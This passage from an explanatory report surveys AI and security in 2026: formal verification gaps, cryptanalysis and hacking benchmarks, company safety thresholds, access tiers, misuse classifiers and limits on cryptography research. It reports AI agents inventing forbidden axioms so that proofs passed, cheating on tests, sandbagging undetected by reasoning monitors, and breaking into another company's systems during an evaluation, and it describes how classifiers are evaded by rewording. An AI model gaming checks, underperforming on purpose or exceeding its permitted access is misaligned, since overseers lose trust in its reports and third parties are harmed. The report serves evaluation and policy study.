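The claim is strongest for memory errors, which account for many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found. Klein and colleagues list several common attacks that can't work against the verified part of seL4, including buffer overflows, in which an attacker sends more data than the program has room for. Verified code already provides some of this protection at scale. According to *Project Everest*, Microsoft's cloud service has used such code since 2021 to check the outer headers of every message on its virtual networks.

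Memory safety doesn't prevent mistakes like the pair of zeros. Java already prevents ordinary memory errors, but its signature checker still accepted forged signatures made of two zeros. To catch that mistake, a proof would have to compare the code with the signature standard, which requires both numbers to be at least 1.

A proof can also be useful when it uncovers no new flaws. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports that a large effort to verify the basic code behind the Rust programming language found no new memory-safety flaws, though it found mistakes in the documentation. Existing tests had evidently worked well. But they could still have missed a memory-safety flaw that an attacker with a much better AI model might find, and the proofs rule that out for the verified functions.

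### Proving the wrong thing

Writing a good specification is harder than it looks. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* uses a sorting program as an example. The output should be in order, but a program that always returns 0, 1, 2 and so on would satisfy that. So the specification should also require the output to have the same length as the input and to contain only numbers from it. A program could still wrongly turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1, so the specification also has to require each number to appear as often in the output as in the input.

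Mistakes like this have already passed verification in security software. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI agents that wrote and verified cryptographic programs. One program, a post-quantum encoder, worked for only one of the standard's parameter sets. Another derived keys with parts in the wrong order, yet every proof about it passed. Conventional tests and human review can catch such errors, so verified software still needs both.

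Late in the xv6 project, the researchers learned that their theorem about surviving crashes was empty, because it assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in a long design document, but nobody had read that far. The researchers corrected the theorem. The checker could not have detected the problem, because the proof of the empty version was valid.

Some organisations may also weaken a specification on purpose. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that when old code fails a proof, its owners can fix everything or weaken the specification until the code passes. A manager with a release deadline may prefer to weaken it. The article recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

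AI can also write the specifications, but not yet reliably. In the SWE-Proof tests, Claude gained nothing from writing its own, and only 56% of them passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only part of what the program should do.

AI is more useful for finding flaws in existing specifications. Ma and colleagues require the original, faulty code to fail each specification. They also make small changes to the correct code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and check that the proof fails. If the proof still holds, the specification is too weak. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed.

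*Specula* (2026) describes a system that writes specifications for existing code and then looks for ways to violate them. It reported 136 bugs in 14 systems and reproduced all of them, though two had no serious consequences. One run took six hours of computing and then an hour and a half of human review. An incomplete specification can still expose a bug, so AI can help find bugs well before people would trust it to define what "secure" means.

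Cryptography is one of the easier areas to verify because published standards already specify what the code should compute, whereas an operating system has no such standard. The main xv6 theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus a much longer model of the processor. People have to trust those definitions, which are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel. Much of that material describes hardware and could be reused for other programs.

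### Timing, hardware and everything around the proof

Most correctness proofs cover what a program computes, but not how long it takes. Suppose a program compares a guess with an eight-letter password and stops at the first wrong letter. It gives the right answer every time, so it meets its specification. But an attacker who can measure the delay can find the letters one at a time, in at most 208 guesses instead of 209 billion. Cryptographers avoid this by writing code whose steps don't depend on the secret, which they can prove separately. The CryptoProver result covers only correct answers, and the xv6 proof doesn't rule out leaks between programs.

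Proofs also assume that the hardware works as described. Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their model of the machine against an emulator, a circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 differences. Many were harmless, but one led them to change their disk model and part of the proof. They also found a bug in the official description of the processor. Even a program proved correct can fail if a faulty memory chip changes a number the program has stored.

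Unverified software around a verified component can undo much of the benefit. Klein and colleagues claim only that their proof removes 7,500 lines of C as a place to attack. An attacker can still look for bugs in the applications that run on seL4. The ChaCha20 proof covers the general version of the code but not the faster versions for particular processors. As verified components become more common, attackers will probably spend more time on the unverified code around them.

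Old code is the largest of these gaps. Developers can sometimes verify it as it stands. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* describes how a team at Amazon did this for widely used encryption and hashing code before the current AI models existed. The xv6 kernel wasn't designed for verification either. But most old programs are far larger, and often nobody remembers exactly what they are supposed to do. It may be easier to have AI translate some of them into a safer language and prove that the two versions behave alike.

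### Cheating and bugs in the checker

An AI under pressure to finish a proof may take an invalid shortcut. An early version of CryptoProver reported that it had proved 97% of the Signal library. When Sun and colleagues audited the result, they found 11 proofs that relied on axioms the agent had made up, all but one of them false. The agent's instructions had prohibited adding axioms. The current version automatically rejects new axioms and changes to the specifications it was given. With a fresh start, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 for $45, so it had been able to do the work without making up axioms.

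Some gaps are harder to see. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examined agent-written proofs about C libraries. The proofs had no visible gaps, but they depended on an unproved statement in the installed verification tools.

The checker can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a proof a few lines long that Lean appeared to accept. The proof used a bug in a function that extracts part of a text. Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Together these results imply that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Lean's kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms showed that the proof had relied on the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the bug in five days.

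AI can help build the independent checkers that guard against such failures. Many verification tools, including the one CryptoProver uses, pass difficult steps to an automatic solver and accept its answer. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes agents that built checkers for solvers' answers and proved the checkers correct, so nobody had to trust the solver for the programs they tested. Bugs in checkers are therefore less of a concern than bad specifications.

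### Correct code for a weak algorithm

None of these improvements helps if the algorithm itself is weak. Even if HAWK's official software had had a perfect proof of correctness, the attack would still have recovered the keys.

The Signal library may turn out to be another example. It implements Curve25519, one of the curves that are weaker than people thought, according to unconfirmed rumours from December 2026. If the rumours are true, the library still computes exactly what its specification requires and the proof is still valid, but its users would need a different algorithm, with new code and a new proof. A proof for a library of this size costs $467 and takes half a day, so it would no longer be the slow part, provided that somebody had already written the specification.

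## Measuring these abilities before release

Before releasing a model, its developer needs to know whether customers could use it to break a cipher or break into a company's network. Developers usually test this by giving the model a set of tasks and counting how many it solves. This worked well while models failed most of the tasks. By late 2026, the best models had solved nearly every task in some of the older tests, and models had found previously unknown attacks in a few tests.

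### Breaking ciphers under exam conditions

The most direct test of cipher-breaking is *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. It has 191 tasks, each built around one cryptographic scheme. All but eight of the schemes come from four NIST competitions, which sought a symmetric cipher (AES won), a hash function, ciphers for small devices, and post-quantum methods. Most are losing entries whose designers hoped they were secure, so the weaknesses are unintentional.

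A task works like this:

1. The model gets the scheme's source code and looks for a weakness.
2. A separate program holds the secret key. It answers only the requests that a real attacker could make, such as encrypting a chosen message.
3. The model writes a script that carries out the whole attack without help.
4. The evaluators run the script against fresh keys. The model succeeds if the script recovers the key, forges a message or does whatever else the task requires.

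Some attacks only tell two encrypted messages apart, which a random guess would do correctly half the time. For these, the script must be right in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which guessing would achieve about once in 800 attempts. Each model had two hours per task and two tries.

Forty-nine of the schemes have known practical attacks. For nearly all of the other 142, Fluri and colleagues could find none, so they tested those schemes at full strength and in up to three weakened versions.

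| Model | Schemes with a known practical attack (49) | Other schemes, in any version (142) | Other schemes, at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 37 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 31 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 61 | 12 |

This ability is recent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, broke only nine of the 49 schemes with known attacks, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none.

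Together, the five models broke 14 of the other schemes at full strength, but only two of those breaks exploited a flaw in the design itself, so the last column is less alarming than it looks. Ten exploited a programming error in the code that the designers had submitted, and two exploited a gap in the written specification. The two design flaws, in SpoC and KINDI, were new as far as Fluri and colleagues know.

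SpoC mixes the key into an internal state and scrambles it with a step that anyone can reverse, so it is secure only if an attacker never learns the whole state. The 128-bit version skips the first scramble when a message is empty. An attacker who gets one empty message and one single-block message encrypted can work out the state, reverse the scramble and recover the key. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 found this attack independently.

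KINDI leaves out a standard safety check to save time. Its designers had published a proof that the check was unnecessary because only one ciphertext could produce each shared key. Mythos 5 found that slightly altered ciphertexts can produce the same key and used this to recover the owner's secret.

Most of the other genuine attacks worked only on weakened schemes. Mythos 5 found them for 38 of the easiest versions but only about eight of the hardest, and the other models each found about one for the hardest versions. Weakening a scheme by the right amount is also difficult. The best known attacks on AES take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven, so adding one round can make a feasible attack infeasible. For less familiar schemes, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 propose the weakened versions, and some of these contained accidental flaws. Eight or nine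 of each model's successes relied on such flaws.

A model may also have read about an attack during training. To check for this, the researchers used AIMer, a Korean signature scheme. A practical attack on it appeared in May 2026, after the reported end of the models' training data. The attacker sees the same secret used with several public settings, and the task gets harder as the number of settings falls. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 recovered the secret from 25 settings, using a trick that isn't in the published paper. No model succeeded with 15, while the published attack needs only 11 and takes about 33 hours. This suggests that the models can do cryptanalysis without remembering the answer, but human experts were still ahead on this problem.

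### How an earlier verdict went out of date

Five months before CryptanalysisBench, *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a much less worrying conclusion. It compared 17 models with human experts on exam questions, proofs and capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver attacks a deliberately flawed system to find a hidden piece of text.

| Part of the test | Best model | Human experts |
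|---|---|---|
| 135 multiple-choice questions | 97.8% | 94.1% (the best expert) |
| 30 proofs | 85.4% | 94.0% |
| 150 puzzles | 56.0% | 81.2% (on 100 of the puzzles) |

Wang and colleagues concluded that models knew textbook material well but struggled with problems that took several steps of reasoning. The models tended to reuse familiar attacks on unfamiliar puzzles, and they did particularly badly on lattice puzzles. Two models even miscalculated the remainder when 44² is divided by 187, which is 66.

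The paper appeared in February 2026 but tested older models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. By June, Mythos Preview had built the attack on HAWK, a lattice scheme, which took far more than a few steps of reasoning. Models also failed for a different reason on CryptanalysisBench. In most of the failures on tasks with a known attack, the model had found the right weakness but ran out of time to write a working program. The two tests are too different to compare their scores directly, and Fluri and colleagues report no human scores. Still, the AICrypto result is not good evidence about the models of late 2026.

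### Hacking tasks and simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs some of the best-known tests of hacking ability. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that models completed apprentice-level tasks half the time, up from about 10% in early 2024. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% at the expert level and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder.

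Percentages like these depend on how hard the tasks are. A time horizon is easier to interpret. The evaluators estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, or a little under threefold growth a year. By February 2026 its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, but the test suite had too few long tasks to show by how much. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

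Short tasks also leave out much of what a real intruder does, such as moving from one computer to the next. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over. An updated version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones, a range that requires 32 steps, in six of ten attempts. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had solved. Both ranges were small and weakly defended.

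The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy. It has stronger security than the older ranges, and nobody deliberately left a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported the results on 1 December. The figures in this table are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs that took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
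|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The models built and repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

A real company would be harder to attack than the test network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

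The missing security team matters because hiding from defenders seems to be one of the models' weaker skills. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Irregular's main test, which uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge at the hardest level.

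### The thresholds in company safety policies

Developers also use tests to decide when a model needs stronger protection. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for this, High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets one for cyberattacks. The Google entries below describe the company's position in late 2025.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What it triggers | Models that have reached it |
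|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Develop working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions | Safeguards before release | Several, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | Safeguards during development as well | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra |
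| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help attackers enough to cause severe additional harm through high-impact attacks | Tighter security for the model and a safety review before release | Gemini 3 Pro reached only the early-warning level |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold in early 2026. The company held back Mythos Preview that April, though no rule required it to.

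OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. Six months later, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, after experts watched the model break out of a hardened browser's sandbox and take full control of a hardened operating system.

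Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and the browser in its own test had its sandbox switched off. The two accounts may differ because the testers chose different targets, but the definition is also open to interpretation. It doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well protected a "hardened" one must be. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support that choice. The definition may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

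None of these thresholds mentions breaking cryptography. A model that found a serious weakness in elliptic curves might not meet either of OpenAI's definitions, because a mathematical weakness isn't an exploit for any particular system. OpenAI could argue that the weakness is a new kind of attack on hardened targets, but only if the model could also carry out the attack. Yet even an attack too slow to carry out could force the whole internet to start replacing a common curve. Google's threshold is broader because it concerns harm, but it still requires the model to help somebody attack. A threshold for cryptanalysis could instead be based on how many bits of security a model can remove from a widely used algorithm.

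### Whether mathematics scores give warning

Developers could use mathematics scores to warn of hacking ability if better mathematics always brought better hacking. Mathematics and hacking scores do rise together. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a complete exploit.

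But two scores near the maximum don't show much about how closely the abilities are linked. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the ExploitBench flaws in training, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on that version and 42.4% on a harder test called ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. So a model that was almost perfect at very hard mathematics failed more than half the time at exploiting unfamiliar flaws. It also came last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, when they could use tools.

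Even different hacking skills don't always improve together, as Irregular's unchanged evasion score shows. Hacking seems to follow programming more closely. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with 4.2 months for software tasks, which it calculated using data from the research organisation METR. Programming matters in cryptanalysis too. On the CryptanalysisBench schemes with known attacks, the five models noticed largely the same weaknesses, and their ranking depended mainly on which could turn a weakness into working code.

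The timing in 2026 also makes mathematics look like a poor early warning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking results in April, more than a month before OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture. A developer who had waited for a famous theorem before testing for hacking would have been too late. (Companies don't always publish as soon as they know, so the abilities may have arrived in a different order.)

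Any two abilities that improve with each new model will appear linked, even if neither helps the other. Mathematical ability probably helps models find security flaws, but the evidence supports only a modest rule for when to test. A jump in mathematics scores is a good reason to retest hacking and cryptanalysis immediately, but a flat score doesn't justify skipping those tests.

### Why a test can miss what a model can do

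A low score may mean only that the model stopped too soon, as Mythos Preview did at first with AES. In an automated test, usually nobody tells the model to continue.

Attackers can also spend far more than most evaluators do. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Mythos Preview produced 400 times as many tokens while developing the AES attack, at a cost that any government and some criminal groups could afford.

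Fluri and colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. With the extra time, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42, and at least one version, weakened or full-strength, of 75 other schemes, up from 61. It broke SIKE, which no model had broken in two hours, after 8.9 hours. Across all versions of the other schemes, 57 tasks changed from failure to success, and in about 49 of these the model had already found the weakness in the shorter run. For a scheme called DME, the model had derived the formula it needed within two hours but had no time left to program the attack, which runs in seconds once finished. A failure in the two-hour test is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is safe from the model.

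When a test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model gets nearly everything right, a much better model can score no higher than the one before it. AISI had this problem with its time-horizon tests. When it removed the token limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could no longer calculate a horizon.

Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately do badly in an evaluation without alerting the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI had instructed it to do this, so the result isn't evidence that Astra does it unprompted. But OpenAI can't rely on those monitors to prove that a low score reflects the model's real ability. In a milder case, on one CryptanalysisBench task, Mythos 5 noted that known attacks existed but that it ought to work from first principles, so it may have held back something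 useful.

Cheating can make a model's score too high or too low. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes tests in which all five models sometimes took shortcuts or broke the rules. This raises the score if nobody notices, but it can also waste the model's time. On full-strength ciphers, GPT-5.5 ran hundreds of sessions looking for a loophole in the test software instead of a weakness in the cipher.

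Safeguards that stop criminals can also stop outside testers from measuring the newest models, leaving the public to rely on the developer's own figures. The safeguards in GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 blocked the CryptanalysisBench tasks, and the researchers could test Mythos 5 only because some of them work at Anthropic.

The largest gap is in measuring attacks that nobody can run. CryptanalysisBench counts an attack only if a script carries it out within the time limit. The improved attack on seven-round AES, the lattice results of November and the rumoured attack on 256-bit curves would therefore score nothing. The benchmark also has no task on those curves. A person or a proof checker has to confirm attacks that can't be run. Fluri and colleagues suggest stating the tasks in a formal language so that a model could submit a proof instead of a working script. Until somebody builds such a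 test, a model could get much better at the kind of cryptanalysis that worries governments without its score changing.

### Tests that produce real attacks

Testing a model on unsolved problems carries a risk that ordinary exams don't, because a model that passes has discovered something the examiners didn't know. The discoveries about SpoC and KINDI were harmless because both had already lost their competitions. But the same benchmark includes weakened versions of AES and ChaCha, two of the most widely used ciphers in the world, as long-term targets.

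Software tests have already exposed flaws in products that people use. While Astra was working through OpenAI's new set of V8 flaws, it found two zero-days that weren't part of the test and used them in an exploit. Irregular's test produced a working attack on a widely used database system and revealed flaws in mobile devices. Both companies said they were reporting the flaws to those who could fix them, and Irregular withheld technical details that could help an attacker.

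A model can also do damage during the test. The intrusion at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents, while taking the ExploitGym test, broke into another company's systems. In August AISI reported that agents in one of its own tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, then resumed most of its work around 1 October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. These limits make the tests safer but less like a real attack, so they may be another reason that tests understate a model's ability.

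In July Anthropic wrote that it would be prudent to consider what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected systems in use. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI faced a version of that question because they had found undisclosed weaknesses while testing unreleased models. A widely used algorithm takes years to replace, so anyone who runs such a test may have to keep the results secret for that long.

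## Restricting models, research and publication

People who find a serious weakness can keep it secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done since their models found flaws in widely used cryptography. Developers can also limit who uses a model and which problems their own staff give it. But these restrictions bind only people who depend on the developer or have agreed to cooperate. They do much less to constrain a rival laboratory with its own model, or people using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

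### Who gets the strongest models

Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* says Anthropic added 150 more, from over 15 countries and sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. The article cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also got access.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a programme that had given vetted security workers looser filters on its less capable models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) describes three tiers, all of which include a version of Mythos.

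| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers who have reported flaws before | Work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malware |
| Red Team | Organisations only | Also breaking into systems with the owner's permission |
| Specialized | A small group authorised to test power grids, flight systems and the like, which Anthropic vets together with the US government | The fewest restrictions |

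Members give up some privacy in return. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* required them to let the company keep their data, and customers who normally forbid this had to set up a separate workspace. The data helps Anthropic investigate if a member turns out to be an attacker or if an attacker steals a member's account.

Help Net Security reported in August that OpenAI has a specialised model for security researchers, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses their requests far less often. But the security firm Calif used the more general GPT-5.6 Sol to discover that two PHP flaws were exploitable, the best-known result from outsiders using OpenAI's models.

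Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. These figures don't show how many of the flaws were fixed. In *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that the project had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

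In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities that came from Anthropic's work, about 0.5% of the year's total. Attackers are known to have exploited only two. Garrity takes this as a sign that Anthropic overstated the danger, but the number exploited would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws in time. The count may also miss many flaws that partners fixed in their own products without crediting Anthropic.

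Anthropic has since offered open-source projects free regular scans, and in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* it promises $35 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws in such projects. The scans still leave maintainers with a lot to check. According to Garrity, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received, rated six as low severity and had not yet assessed the other nine.

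Restricted access gives defenders a short head start. OpenAI announced similar abilities in June, about two months after Glasswing began, and Anthropic does not control who uses a rival's model. When an open-weight model becomes equally good, vetting will no longer keep the ability from anyone, and the only lasting benefit will be the fixes people made during the head start.

### How misuse classifiers decide

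A misuse classifier is a separate AI system that reads a conversation and estimates whether the user is asking for something harmful. Developers train it on many examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests. If its score passes a threshold, the classifier blocks the answer.

The security company Cycode says Anthropic's classifiers sort cyber requests into two categories. They always block requests with almost no honest purpose, such as writing ransomware. They also block work that both defenders and attackers do, such as exploiting a flaw, but vetted users can get permission for it.

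The dual-use category is difficult because an attacker and an honest tester may ask for the same thing. Secure.com's *What is a Cyber Verification Program (CVP)?* gives the example of a tester who writes an exploit for a client and a criminal who writes the same exploit. The classifier would need information about who is asking to tell their requests apart.

Even a very accurate classifier would block many honest requests. Suppose a model gets a million security requests and one in a thousand is malicious. A classifier that catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest would block 990 malicious requests and 19,980 honest ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests would be honest.

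An attacker can also reword a request and try again. If each rewording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. Developers can reduce this risk by closing accounts that keep triggering the classifier.

Vetting users helps with both problems. A much smaller share of a vetted group's requests is malicious, and the developer knows who made each request, so it can loosen the filter without letting many attackers through.

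Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that US and British government testers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers both before and after release. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview, and that as far as it knew nobody else had either. By October, Anthropic's publicly available models had filters that "block most cyber work", according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). These filters make misuse harder, but they also seriously hinder honest users.

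AI models may soon refuse more of cryptographers' requests. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. But honest researchers also look for such attacks, to test whether an algorithm is safe. Filters had already blocked GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 from attempting the tasks in CryptanalysisBench. In June the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen used two commercial models to show that a claimed attack on HAWK didn't work. A strict filter might stop someone from checking a similar claim about ML-KEM when people urgently needed to know whether it was true.

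The published descriptions of Anthropic's tiers are about defending and testing computer systems, so it is unclear where a cryptographer would apply. It would be sensible to add a tier for cryptanalysis, whose members would agree in advance how to report dangerous findings.

None of this affects a rival's model. Someone who runs an open-weight model can simply leave the classifier out.

### Protecting the weights

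A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. Anyone who copied them could run the model on their own computers, with no classifier and no record of what they asked. A single theft could therefore defeat all the restrictions on who may use the model.

Developers can make model weights harder to steal by giving few people access and by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, which gives security staff a good chance to notice. But the limit has to withstand deliberate attack, and the software that enforces it may have flaws of the kind these models are good at finding. The intrusion at Hugging Face also showed that a developer's own models can pose a threat during a test.

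Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details. Publishing the details could help thieves, but outsiders can't judge whether the protection is adequate without knowing what it involves.

A mathematical discovery is much easier to steal than a model. The central idea of the HAWK attack is to flip the sign of certain terms in the key and solve the resulting equations. An expert could memorise that in a few minutes, and a limit on outgoing data would not stop them. The companies have also restricted access to the December findings, but that protection depends mostly on the people who know the findings keeping them secret.

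Protecting a model's weights matters most against a government or criminal group that can't train a comparable model itself. It doesn't stop more capable rivals from training their own, and it doesn't apply to open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

### Whether researchers should avoid code-breaking problems

A developer could also tell its staff not to look for weaknesses in cryptography. On 30 November The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. In a passage quoted by int08h, Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He named factoring, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability, the family of logic puzzles that includes 3-SAT.

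Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* reports that some of this work continued after the instruction on a "need to know" basis, but that staff could no longer ask the models about cryptography or use them for their own open-ended projects. OpenAI declined to comment, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* (2026), so it isn't clear how widely the rule applies.

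Faisal contrasted OpenAI's caution with Anthropic's decision to publish its lattice papers that evening. The difference looked smaller five days later, when both companies confirmed they had found other weaknesses and were keeping them secret. They also said they test what their models can do in cryptography before release. Neither company has published the dates of the discoveries, so outsiders don't know whether Chen's message came before or after OpenAI's.

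The best argument for Chen's rule is that nobody can undo a discovery. If hundreds of researchers can look for an attack on elliptic curves, one of them may find it, and the company would then hold a secret that could do enormous damage if it leaked. Delay also helps because organisations are gradually replacing elliptic-curve cryptography, so an attack discovered in 2032 would expose fewer systems than one discovered today. If OpenAI's internal models are far ahead of everyone else's, an attack that its staff don't look for might stay unknown until it no longer matters much.

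*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), a Fortune article from 4 December, argues against slowing research. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, agrees that anyone who finds a threat to a system in use should be careful about disclosing it. But she argues that people trust these systems because they have survived decades of open attack, and that discoveries can't be contained within a few laboratories or one country. If the laboratories that would warn everyone stop looking for weaknesses, others that wouldn't may find them first.

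Goldwasser discloses a commercial interest as a co-founder of Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and it usually relies on structured lattices. Her interest is a reason for some caution about the article's reassurances on lattices, but it has little bearing on the argument about rivals.

The disagreement depends largely on how soon someone else would find the same weakness. Suppose a rival that gives no warning would need 24 months to find it without help, or 12 months after hearing that it exists.

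| What the first laboratory does | Rival has the attack after | Warning for defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 24 months | None |
| Finds it, keeps the method secret and warns people | 12 months | 12 months |
| Finds it, but the method leaks at once | 0 months | None |

Looking is worthwhile if a leak is unlikely and defenders use the 12 months well. If the rival would have needed 20 years, not looking would probably be better, because most systems would have changed algorithms by then.

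The evidence from 2026 suggests that rivals are usually close behind. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though perhaps not the same ones. Cong Ling's group was close to the attack on HAWK when Claude found it, and two security firms independently found the PHP flaws. Goldwasser therefore seems right that the leading laboratories should keep looking for weaknesses. They don't need to let every employee look, since a small team with good security could do most of the useful work. OpenAI's rule may already allow roughly this.

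However, the list of forbidden subjects is too broad. Engineers use Boolean satisfiability to design computer chips and verify software, so avoiding it would slow defensive work. Finding a weakness in a scheme that nobody uses yet, as with HAWK, does little harm and prevents people from choosing a weak scheme. The rule would be better if it depended on whether people already rely on the particular algorithm.

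Governments have tried to restrict cryptographic knowledge before, without much success. int08h writes that in the 1980s the NSA wanted a standing committee to review academic papers on cryptography before publication. In the 1990s the US classed strong encryption software as a munition. The engineer Phil Karn could export a book of encryption code but needed a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk. A company can more easily enforce rules on its own staff, but it can't stop a foreign laboratory from working on the same problems. It also can't control whether an outside researcher using an open-weight model reports a weakness privately or posts it online.

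### Why mathematical weaknesses are hard to disclose

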